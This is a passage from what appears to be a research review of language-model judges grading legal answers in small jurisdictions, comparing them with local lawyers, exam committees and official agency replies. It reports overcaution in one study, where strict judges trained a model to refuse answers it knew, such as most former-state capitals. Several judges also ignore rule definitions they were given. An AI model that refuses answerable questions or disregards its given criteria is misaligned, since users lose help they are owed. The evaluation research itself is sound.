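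The judge may also find the wrong law, since the system of Findeis and colleagues relied on the language model to judge the search results. In Kumar and colleagues' test with a wrong document, the judge made extra false complaints, but it also found more of the real errors than it did with no document (76% against 61%), apparently because it flagged more text of every kind. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught would think the wrong statute was helping.

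Obviously irrelevant documents seem less dangerous. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether user requests containing slang or events from after July 2024 were safe. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, while an explanation of an unrelated term barely changed it. A neighbouring state's tenancy act is a harder test because it looks relevant.

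None of these experiments gave the judge model a statute. The closest legal work gives the judge other material. GreekBarBench uses rubrics that experts marked, and in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given an agency's official answers agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time.

### When the reference contradicts memory

All of this assumes that the judge treats the text it is given as true. *Judging Against the Reference* tested that assumption by having judges decide whether candidate answers were correct according to reference answers that contradicted the judges' memorised knowledge.

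The researchers took questions from four datasets: NaturalQuestions-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). They replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. For example, when the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the answer the judge would have given. Each judge graded one candidate answer that matched the reference and one that contradicted it.

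They tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. With the original references, the leading judges usually graded more than 90% of answers correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of them lost after the swap.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
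| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | none |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test, because half of the answers matched the reference. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2% on science questions with random swaps, so it must have rejected at least 27.6% of the answers that matched the reference and accepted at least 27.6% of those that contradicted it. Across the judges, rejecting matching answers was the bigger problem.

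When the researchers instead swapped in a reference that the judge already believed, the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions but struggled when the reference contradicted what they believed. They lost more accuracy when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more on stable facts than on facts that change quickly.

The paper concludes that more capable models don't solve the problem, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The thinking version of Qwen 3 30B, which reasons at length before it answers, also lost far less than the ordinary version. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore have little trouble with a clear reference. The problem is more likely to affect evaluators who use a small, cheap model to grade thousands of answers.

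The researchers tried several prompts, but only on GPT-4o. Firmer instructions reduced the loss from random swaps on science questions (48.7 to 34.1 points) but barely changed the loss from plausible ones (22.0 to 20.2). Worked examples mostly made little difference or increased the loss. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss from plausible swaps on PopQA (10.9 to 2.3 points), but it raised the loss from random swaps on science questions to 66.2 points, because the model's reasoning led it back to what it already believed.

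In the deposit example, an expert might write "14 days" as the reference answer while the judge learned "30 days" from a larger country's law. If the judge grades from its training instead of the reference, it will reject a chatbot that says 14 days and pass one that says 30.

Still, the swapped references were deliberately false, while a correct local rule is only unfamiliar. A judge has some reason to reject Joyce John II as a goalkeeper, but a 14-day deadline is ordinary. The plausible swaps are therefore a better guide than the random ones to how judges will grade legal answers. A judge with no knowledge of the small state's tenancy law may also have no belief that conflicts with the reference. The danger is greatest when the judge has learned another country's rule well and applies it to the small state.

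The losses in the table also apply only to questions where the judge's memory conflicts with the reference. If that happens on a fifth of an evaluator's questions and accuracy falls by 22 points on those, overall accuracy falls by about four points. But the errors would be concentrated on questions where local law differs from the law of larger countries, which chatbots are also likely to get wrong.

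Showing the judge the question may be enough to make it rely on its own belief. On one set of questions and answers, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. Removing the question is rarely an option in law, because the judge needs it to know where the user lives.

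A judge that always followed its reference, however, would miss any errors in it. Some of Krumdick and colleagues' judges detected that a reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway. That would be useful if the legislature had changed the deadline since the expert wrote the reference. An evaluator could keep this benefit by having the judge grade strictly by the reference and report possible errors in it in a separate field.

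### When local law changes what counts as harmful

What judges treat as harmful may be harder to change than what they treat as true. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of an unsafe request and checked whether their 13 judges applied the new one. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral requests for information on sensitive subjects as unsafe.

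On a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new definitions, but on average they changed about 5%. They had done equally well under the standard definition whether or not the prompt included it, which suggests that they were using the boundary they had learned in training. A judge can therefore agree well with human graders without using its instructions.

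Most judges correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could follow a definition in principle. But some, including the Claude models, misjudged between 15% and 45% of the requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense and had nothing to do with sport. The danger of these requests seems to have kept the judges from labelling them safe, as the rule required.

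Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to grading an answer that helps with something local law forbids. Instructions for secretly recording a phone call look harmless to a judge that learned what counts as harm from places where such recording is legal. Telling the judge that this state prohibits it may not be enough to change the grade. A judge may also keep rejecting advice about something that is lawful locally but restricted in most other places.

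When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2, with the same categories as before, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, though they still did not follow them fully. An evaluator could do the same with local law, for example by defining class 1 as answers that explain how to record a call without telling the other person and class 2 as all other answers. Judges might also follow a real statute more readily than an invented policy, but the study did not test this.

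### When another model learns from the grades

A wrong grade does more damage when a system acts on it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models revised their answers in response to a judge's criticism. The original answers met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After one revision based on criticism from a judge that had not seen those instructions, the answers met only 70%. When the models were told to revise but given no criticism, their answers met 87%. In law, such a judge might lead a chatbot to change a correct answer of 14 days to 30.

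Developers also use a judge's grades as rewards in training, so that the model learns to give answers the judge accepts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used such rewards to train small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 of the 17 questions on this subject among the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. After training, it refused to name 98% of them, though it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

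The judge was fairly well informed and gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. It rejected the answer because the researchers had set it to accept only about a third of the untrained model's answers, which meant an answer needed more than 98%. They chose a strict setting because a lenient judge teaches a model to answer everything. Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give, getting 94% of them right when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

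To confirm the cause, they used a less strict grader that accepted about as many answers as a proper answer key would. They then set its verdicts on the 12 answers by hand. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. With the stricter setting, rejecting four of the 12 raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

A small country's law could disappear from a chatbot's answers in the same way. Suppose a developer's training set contains a dozen correct answers about that country's employment law, and a strict judge rejects most of them because its confidence is lower on the rules there. The chatbot may learn to tell everyone from that country to consult a lawyer, including people whose questions it could have answered. Someone owed notice pay might then never find out.

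The developer might not notice this loss, because models trained with the doubtful judges refused about as many questions they could have answered as models trained with random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 new questions). Their refusals were concentrated in particular subjects, so breaking refusals down by country would show the loss. Using a majority vote of five judges still removed 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals from the two models in the study, because the judges shared the doubt.

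False passes spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A lenient judge still did harm, because its model never learned to withhold answers. Llama trained with a lenient judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with an answer key.

It is unknown whether the same thing happens with legal advice. Yue and Vance tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters and answers of a few words. A model can detect a country's name at least as easily as the idea of a former state, so the risk seems real.

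Giving the judge the correct answers prevented the loss entirely, as did using a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Using no judge and rewarding the answer on which most of the model's own samples agreed preserved about nine in ten of the capitals and worked nearly as well as an answer key overall. But this method is risky for local law, because a model that consistently gives the larger country's 30 days would be rewarded for it.

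## Judge models compared with local lawyers and examiners

In a few studies outside English-speaking countries, a judge model and qualified local people graded the same legal writing. The results range from close agreement in Greece to almost total disagreement in Poland. The judge models in both countries had a correct answer to compare with, so the lack of one can't explain the difference.

### Three judgments for a Polish appeal chamber

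Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes about public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a public body wrongly rejected its bid. Candidates for the chamber take a multiple-choice test, then have two hours to draft a judgment on an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small model trained mainly on Polish text, on both parts of the exam after the human candidates had finished. The official exam committee graded the models' answers.

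On the 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 72% from memory and 74% with a system that searched statutes, commentary and past rulings. Bielik scored 64% and 70%. Claude also scored 64% from memory, but with the search system it answered only 30 questions before time ran out and got 20 right.

Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to grade the three written judgments that the committee had graded. The table shows both sets of points.

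| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: judge | Claude: committee | Claude: judge | Bielik: committee | Bielik: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic, or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
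| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

A candidate needed at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee failed all three judgments on both grounds, while the judge model's totals were high enough to pass all three. Their scores were close only on language and style, and only for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

The judge model was given the correct legal analysis. Its prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, lists 12 correct points about the case, including the right appeal fee (15,000 zloty) and the point that the public body should have asked the bidder for the missing documents under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. The prompt also instructs the judge model to check whether the judgment contains the required provisions. The rest of the paper is less clear, because the methods section mentions only a persona, the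 grading criteria and scoring instructions, while the results section adds the correct legal analysis.

In at least one case, the judge identified an important error but barely penalised it. Bielik had relied on Article 107(3) when the answer depended on Article 107(2). GPT-4o labelled this a "minor" discrepancy and gave 28 points out of 30. A judge that graded the tenant's deposit answer the same way would flag that the chatbot gave 30 days instead of 14, but deduct only two points.

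GPT-4o missed other errors altogether. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that do not exist, but GPT-4o wrote that Claude had referenced the provisions correctly. The 12 points did not include the text of the statute, so the judge could recognise an invented article only from memory. The committee also faulted the composition of the adjudicating panel in all three judgments. One of the 12 points covered the size of the panel, but none of GPT-4o's comments mention it.

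Part of the gap probably comes from marking conventions that were never written down for the judge model. The committee criticised Bielik and GPT-4.1 for merely repeating provisions that the exam question had already cited. An experienced examiner knows that copying from the question earns nothing, but a judge model that checks for the right article numbers will find some of them in a copied answer. The prompt also left out the rule that a fundamental error means failure. The criteria may have differed slightly too, since the results table labels the fourth one as logical reasoning, but the prompt defines it as the precision and clarity of the ruling.

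The comments on Bielik are especially hard to reconcile. The committee found its text too short to understand, whereas GPT-4o labeled some sections verbose and repetitive.

This evidence is striking, but it consists of only three scripts on one case, each graded once by a model from 2024. If the scripts were independent, a judge that wrongly passes only 37% of failing scripts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all three. They shared a case and a prompt, so they were not independent, and the true rate is even less certain. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, because the rules on exam secrecy prevented a blind comparison. Its members said this did not affect their grades. It may have made them somewhat stricter, but prejudice is unlikely to explain a 77-point difference on Bielik, especially as the same committee gave 18 out of 20 points for structure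 to GPT-4.1.

Another part of the study suggests that GPT-4o could handle narrower questions. Karp and colleagues gave models the facts of 101 appeals and a simplified version of the relevant rules, then asked them to work out formal details. GPT-4o gave the correct fee in 94.1% of cases and the correct starting date for the appeal deadline in 95.1%. It might therefore have graded better by answering 12 separate questions, such as whether the judgment sets the fee at 15,000 zloty, than by giving a single score out of 30, but the researchers did not test this.

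### The Greek bar exam

The Greek study is much larger. For *GreekBarBench*, two licensed Greek lawyers graded answers by five models to each of 87 bar exam questions. They gave every answer separate scores from 1 to 10 for its handling of the facts, its citations and its analysis, which makes 1,305 scores. The lawyers agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that works for graded scores) of 0.74.

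The researchers then tested seven models as judges. Each judge saw the facts, the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The researchers compared the judges with the lawyers using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), a statistic from machine translation research. SPA measures how closely a judge's confidence that one system is better than another matches the lawyers' confidence.

The calculation starts with a pair of systems, A and B, and the gap between their average scores. A program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual questions and recalculates the gap, and does this 1,000 times. The share of these shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one is the *p*-value. A value near 0 means strong evidence that A is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence that B is better, and 0.5 means the scores don't favour either. The program does this once with the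 experts' scores (*p*ʰ) and once with the judge's scores (*p*ᵐ). For *N* systems,

SPA = [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] × Σ (1 − |*p*ʰ − *p*ᵐ|),

where the sum runs over all pairs of systems. Suppose the lawyers' scores give a *p*-value of 0.03 for a pair. A judge with 0.20 earns 0.83 for that pair, and a judge that confidently prefers the other system, with 0.97, earns only 0.06. A judge that can't tell the two apart, with 0.50, still earns 0.53. A score of 0.7 is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

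Each judge model graded the answers with two versions of the prompt. In one, the reference answer was plain text. In the other, the lawyers had marked which passages dealt with facts, citations and analysis, and highlighted the words that an answer had to get right. They did not assign points to these words, which kept the work manageable. The preprint and the published paper report quite different results for the same judge models, so the table shows both.

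| Judge | Preprint: plain | Preprint: marked | Published: plain | Published: marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| Krikri 8B (a Greek model) | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.708 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 | 0.675 | 0.416 |

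In the preprint of *GreekBarBench*, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.723 as a judge without the key passages marked, and marking them seemed to turn it from a mediocre judge into an excellent one. In the published version, which averages three runs, it scored 0.851 without marking and gained only 0.011 from it. The three runs varied far too little to explain the difference between the two unmarked scores, so something else in the set-up probably changed between versions. There is better evidence that marking harms weaker judges, since Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano did worse with the marked answers in both versions. An evaluator who uses a small, cheap judge should therefore check that a more detailed rubric helps it.

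The two lawyers had an SPA of 0.85 with each other, so the best judge seems to match a lawyer. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because its SPA measures agreement with the two lawyers' combined scores, which contain less random error than one lawyer's scores and are easier to match.

Even so, the result is encouraging for small jurisdictions, because GPT-4.1-mini did not know Greek law well but could still rank other models about as well as a lawyer when it had a lawyer's answer to compare with. When it answered the exam questions without any legal texts, it averaged 5.73 out of 10, below the pass mark of 6. With the exact articles it needed, it averaged 8.44, though it graded both sets of answers itself. GPT-4.1 was clearly better at answering the questions but no better at judging the answers.

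The judge also showed no sign of the extreme leniency of GPT-4o in Poland. The lawyers' averages for four models on the 2024 exam ranged from 7.14 to 7.55. The judge's averages for the same models on all 310 benchmark questions were 0.2 to 0.4 points higher. This is only a rough check because the questions differed, but a judge that lenient would have given almost every model close to full marks.

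One weakness is that the reference answers reflect the law in the year of each exam, so some of them may now be outdated.

### German exam solutions and judges from 2026

Both studies used judge models that are now old. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on German law. Germany is not a small jurisdiction, but the study is useful because it shows how far current judge models differ from human graders when the models have good materials.

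The team wrote 15 new exam cases with reference solutions. For each case, they selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three people graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. These graders had roughly the training of someone taking the first state exam in law, so they were less qualified than the Greek lawyers or the Polish committee. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same reference solutions and 100-point rubric.

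| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the average human grade | Written by people, with or without AI (30) | Written by models (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average size of the difference, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Judge's average minus the graders' average | -0.01 | -0.47 |

On average, the judge was about as strict as the graders, but its score for a single model-written solution was typically 13 points away from their average, a large gap when the pass mark is 50. The second column matters more for evaluating a chatbot, and agreement there was lower on every measure except the average difference, which stayed close to zero. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62 on whether the solution reached the correct result, the part of the rubric closest to legal harm. But with only 15 model-written solutions, a single changed verdict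 can move kappa by more than 0.1, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Human graders also disagreed a great deal. The highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. Nagl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' exams. On Germany's 18-point scale, the gap between the highest and lowest grade for an exam averaged 6.47 points. No judge model could agree closely with all of these graders. An evaluator who relies on a single local lawyer may therefore mistake some of that lawyer's quirks for the judge model's errors.

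A judge model given a reference solution might simply reward answers that use the same words. Nagl and colleagues checked this by comparing the judge's errors with how much wording each solution shared with the reference. The judge gave solutions with a lot of shared wording less credit than the human graders did. This suggests that it was not just matching phrases, although 45 solutions are too few to be sure.

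An average difference near zero can also hide opposite errors. The human graders scored only two solutions by Llama 4, the weakest model. They gave these an average of 19.9 points and passed neither. The judge gave all 15 of Llama 4's solutions an average of 37.8 and passed three. The human graders scored one solution by DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it an average of 77.6, while the judge's average for that model was 56.1. The human and judge averages cover different sets of solutions, so these comparisons are weak evidence. But if the judge scores bad work too high and good work too low, the average difference would not reveal its false passes.

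### Why a good ranking can hide bad grades

Nagl and colleagues gave the same prompt and solutions to five other judges. The table compares all six.

| Judge | Average difference from human graders on model-written solutions | Solutions passed, averaged over 12 models | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | -0.5 | 62% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.4 | 58% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5.8 | 59% | 0.94 |
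| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.9 | 71% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +16.7 | 88% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +18.2 | 74% | 0.92 |

All six judges ranked the 12 chatbots in nearly the same order, so someone choosing between chatbots could use any of the judges. But the chatbots' measured failure rate was 12% with Qwen as the judge and 42% with Opus. Llama 4 averaged 51.8 points with Qwen, just above the pass mark, and 29.0 with Opus.

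This happens because rankings and correlations don't change when a judge adds the same amount to every score. If a judge gave each Greek answer two points more than the lawyers did, its SPA would be a perfect 1, but it would pass many answers that the lawyers failed. Random errors on single answers also mostly cancel out over 87 questions, so a judge can rank a system correctly and still pass an answer that would cost a tenant their deposit.

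The Polish grades are an extreme example of how little correlation reveals about false passes. The correlation between the committee's three totals (37, 30 and 8) and the judge's (88, 90 and 85) is 0.80, higher than the 0.76 for human-written solutions in the German study, yet the judge wrongly passed every script. Three scripts are too few for the correlation to be useful evidence about the judge itself.

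When Nagl and colleagues subtracted from each judge's scores its average difference from the human graders, the range of pass rates across the six judges narrowed from 58–88% to 46–62%. The judges still made errors on individual solutions, and none passed a formal test of whether it could replace one of the human graders on model-written work. Two passed on human-written work, though the samples were too small to be conclusive.

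### Swiss translations and other exams

Some of the Swiss evidence concerns translation, where a judge model needs less legal knowledge. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) collects official translations of Swiss statutes, court press releases and headnotes (short summaries of important court decisions). People with Swiss law degrees scored 200 machine translations of statutes and headnotes on a scale of 0 to 100, with two people scoring each one. They had the official translation as a reference and agreed beforehand how many points to deduct for different errors.

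The experts still agreed less on headnotes than on statutes. A judge model will probably also agree less with any one expert on headnotes, even if it grades both kinds of text equally well. Niklaus and colleagues used the experts' scores to develop SwiLTra-Judge, and report that it matched the experts better than the other automatic measures they tried. GreekBarBench notes that their work, like its own, found that a smaller model judged better than a larger one.

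Niklaus and colleagues also suggest that a flawed source text may have misled the automatic judge. All the translation systems scored lower when translating from English than from German, French or Italian. The English versions of Swiss laws are themselves translations with no legal force, and the lawyers on the team found them less precise in places. The same problem could easily arise in a small jurisdiction if an evaluator who can't read the local language gives the judge an unofficial English translation of the statute. If the translator wrote "days" where the original has "working days", the judge would reject correct answers.

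Two other projects have used judge models on law exams. According to Nagl and colleagues, LEXam contains 7,537 questions from 340 Swiss law exams and checked a group of judge models against human experts. OAB-Bench uses the Brazilian bar exam and gives the judge model the examiners' published marking guidelines, which include a model answer with comments and a table of points for each part. This seems ideal for a small jurisdiction, because local examiners have already written the rubric.

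However, the guidelines are complicated, and OAB-Bench used an expensive judge, OpenAI's o1. GreekBarBench reports that grading a single model this way cost about $50, while its own evaluation of 13 models, with three runs each, cost about $100. Neither LEXam nor OAB-Bench had released its human grades as a separate test set when GreekBarBench came out. Researchers who don't have those grades must pay lawyers again to check a newer judge. GreekBarBench did publish its lawyers' scores, so anyone can test a current model against them.

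*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned judge models. Only 33 used a judge model for several languages or for a language with few resources. Of those 33, only Niklaus and colleagues combined the verdicts of several different judge models.

### Why the results differ

The three exam studies differ in almost every respect.

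| | Poland | Greece | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Official exam committee | Two licensed lawyers | Three people per solution, around first state exam level |
| Work graded | 3 full judgments | 435 answers to exam questions | 45 case solutions |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Seven models, best GPT-4.1-mini | Six models from 2026 |
| Reference | List of 12 correct points | Full answer | Full solution |
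| Scoring instructions | One or two sentences per criterion | Three defined scores, with or without marked passages | Detailed levels for ten criteria |
| Main result | Judge 51 to 77 points too high | SPA up to 0.862 | Correlation of 0.64 on model-written work |

The choice of judge matters. When Nagl and colleagues changed only the judge, the average grade for the 15 model-written solutions moved by almost 19 points. But their most generous judge gave grades only about 18 points too high, compared with at least 51 in Poland. Unless GPT-4o is far more lenient than any of these newer models, something else must have contributed.

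Differences in the scoring instructions may explain why the German and Polish results differ. The German prompt describes what earns a high, middle or low score on each criterion, and forbids points for legal buzzwords that the writer never applies to the facts. The Polish prompt allows up to 30 points for legal provisions but doesn't explain what would deserve 10 or 20. It was also in English, although the judgments were in Polish. The German study used German throughout. Nobody has tried both kinds of instructions on the same scripts, so the data can't show how much either difference matters. The Greek study compared two prompts, but it reported only how well each judge ranked the systems.

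Earlier experiments found that judge models sometimes overrule a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. This might explain some of the errors that GPT-4o missed in Poland. It doesn't explain the grade for Bielik's use of Article 107, because there the judge model identified the conflict and followed the reference, but treated the mistake as unimportant.

The quality of the candidate answers may matter as much as the judge. A lenient judge looks accurate when most answers are good. All three Polish scripts were bad, but in Greece, four of the five models that the lawyers graded on the 2024 exam averaged more than 7 out of 10. The Greek study therefore provides little evidence about whether its judge would catch a seriously wrong answer. To measure false passes, an evaluator needs many answers that a local lawyer has failed, and a random sample from a strong chatbot may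 contain hardly any.

Differences between the human graders are the hardest to assess. The Polish committee gave all three scripts zero for legal provisions, and another committee might have given them a few points. The German graders' disagreements suggest that two sets of examiners could easily differ by 20 points on the same script, but that would still leave most of the Polish gap unexplained.

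A small follow-up could answer several of these questions by giving the same three judgments to a current judge model, first with the prompt Karp and colleagues published and then with more detailed instructions. If the model gave low grades both times, GPT-4o's age would be the likely cause of the earlier high grades. If it gave low grades only with the detailed instructions, the likely cause would be the original prompt. Three judgments would be too few to measure an error rate, but they might be enough to show a difference this large.

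A judge model that agreed perfectly with examiners might still miss legal harms, because exams reward skills that a chatbot's users may not care about. In the Polish exam, the final decision counts for much less than the reasoning, and Claude received 30 points for a ruling that was largely correct. The German rubric gives 20 points out of 100 for the correct result and sets the pass mark at 50, so a well-argued solution with the wrong result can pass. For the tenant trying to recover a deposit, an answer with the wrong deadline is a failure, even if it is polite and well organised. The Polish rule that a fundamental error means failure, whatever the total score, is better suited to grading such an answer, provided the rubric names the errors that count as fundamental.

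## Judge models compared with official answers on administrative rules

Evaluators who can't afford a local lawyer may be able to give the judge model reference answers that a public authority has already written. Tax offices, benefit agencies and fire services answer questions about their own rules, and some publish their replies.

### Fire-safety questions in South Korea

*Beyond Case Law* tests this approach most directly. Researchers at Seoul National University collected 876 questions in Korean from a government petition portal, along with the National Fire Agency's official replies. Of these questions, 46.6% concerned installation methods and technical standards, and 28.3% administrative procedures and management duties.

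When GPT-4o answered questions about these South Korean rules without any documents, the judge accepted only 24.5% of its answers. GPT-4o's poor knowledge of the rules makes the results relevant to small jurisdictions, even though South Korea has about 50 million people.

The rules also come in several layers, from acts down to technical standards. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts toward the floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", a status that brings extra duties such as installing sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test, but a decree under the Building Act defines floor area. A judge model given only the fire-safety decree could not have checked the answer. Searching for the missing text often fails, since the best method the researchers tried found only 58% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results.

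The official replies avoid this problem because the agency's officers have already followed the references. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, received the question, the official reply and the candidate answer. It returned 1 if the candidate answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete, and 0 otherwise. Two of the paper's authors then graded answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
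|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% (false passes) | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% (false alarms) | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge's 88.3% agreement with the official answers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8 of 72.0) and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones (0.9 of 28.0).

Karp and colleagues found the opposite in Poland, where the same model passed every failing exam script. The result here is also surprising because GPT-4o was grading its own answers and would be expected to miss its own mistakes. The official reply probably prevented this by supplying the rule that GPT-4o lacked. The task was also simpler than grading a full judgment, because the replies were short and the judge only had to accept or reject each answer.

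The 3% figure is uncertain because the paper gives percentages but not the number of answers graded. If all 876 answers were graded, there were eight false passes among about 245 incorrect answers. If 300 were graded, there were about three among 84, and the true rate could be as high as 10%.

The error rates also apply only to GPT-4o's answers. With the relevant provisions in the prompt, two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Exaone 3.5 7.8B, did about equally well on multiple-choice questions about these rules (79.5% and 81.7%). But when they answered the public's questions, again with the provisions in the prompt, the judge accepted 18.0% of Qwen's answers and 47.3% of Exaone's. Exaone may be better at writing such answers, or something about Qwen's style may be lowering the judge's grades. Human grades for a sample of each model's answers would help to settle this.

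The researchers also had the judge choose between each model's answer and the official reply. When Exaone 7.8B received the relevant provisions, the judge accepted 47.3% of its answers as correct, up from 14.0%, but preferred 13.5% of them to the official reply, down from 15.1%. An evaluator who looked only at preferences would have missed a large improvement in accuracy.

### Grading without legal training

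The grading required no specialised legal expertise, yet the two authors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. They mostly had to compare each answer with the official reply and the relevant provisions. For example, someone asked whether a battery storage system could share a water inlet with the sprinklers. The agency replied that it needs a separate inlet, while GPT-4o relied on the sprinkler standard and answered that sharing was fine. Any careful reader of Korean can see the conflict. Grading against official answers could greatly reduce the legal work in a small jurisdiction, because one answer can be used to grade many chatbots.

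High agreement only shows that the two authors understood the official replies the same way. A fire-safety lawyer might have graded some answers differently, and two of the paper's examples show how.

In one case, a user asked whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and advised the user to check the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o instead listed eight kinds of exempt places, including rooms with very high ceilings and places containing corrosive gas. The judge rejected this answer and the human graders accepted it, so it counts as a false alarm. But the answer leaves open whether this ramp qualifies, and it omits the advice to ask the fire station. A lawyer might well have agreed with the judge. If so, the judge's actual false alarm rate is below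 15%.

The paper's example of a false pass is about which office to contact. Someone at a military base did not know when a building had been approved for use, which determines the deadline for its first fire-safety inspection. The agency told them to ask the Ministry of National Defense. GPT-4o suggested checking the regulations or asking the fire authorities. The judge accepted this answer, but the human graders penalised it for omitting the ministry. The paper explains the disagreement inconsistently, saying in one passage that the graders were right and in another that GPT-4o's advice was a correct equivalent. The choice of office matters to the person asking because contacting the wrong one can cause them to miss a deadline.

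Both the judge model and the human graders treated the official reply as correct, so the study can't show how often the agency was wrong or left out something the user needed. A court may also later reject an agency's reading of the law. The questions came from people who knew enough to ask the fire agency, many of them practitioners, so an evaluator may learn little from them about how a judge model would grade answers for a tenant who doesn't know that a rule exists.

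### Answers that follow the text but are still wrong

When there is no official reply, an evaluator can give the judge model the agency's policy and have it check whether the chatbot's answer follows that policy. This is called groundedness, and it is easier to check than correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* measured both for a student-policy chatbot that deals with postponed exams. The chatbot's developers, at MacEwan University in Canada, wrote its ten passages of policy and procedure themselves, loosely following the university's real policy. The judge model could not have memorised these exact rules, so the study is a useful stand-in for a test on an obscure local authority's rules.

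Three people graded the chatbot's answers to 43 questions on both properties, using a scale from 0 to 2. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw three examples of graded answers and the passages the chatbot had retrieved. The table shows agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of people | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Judge and people, compressed chatbot | 0.400 | 0.144 |
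| Judge and people, full-precision chatbot | 0.389 | 0.463 |

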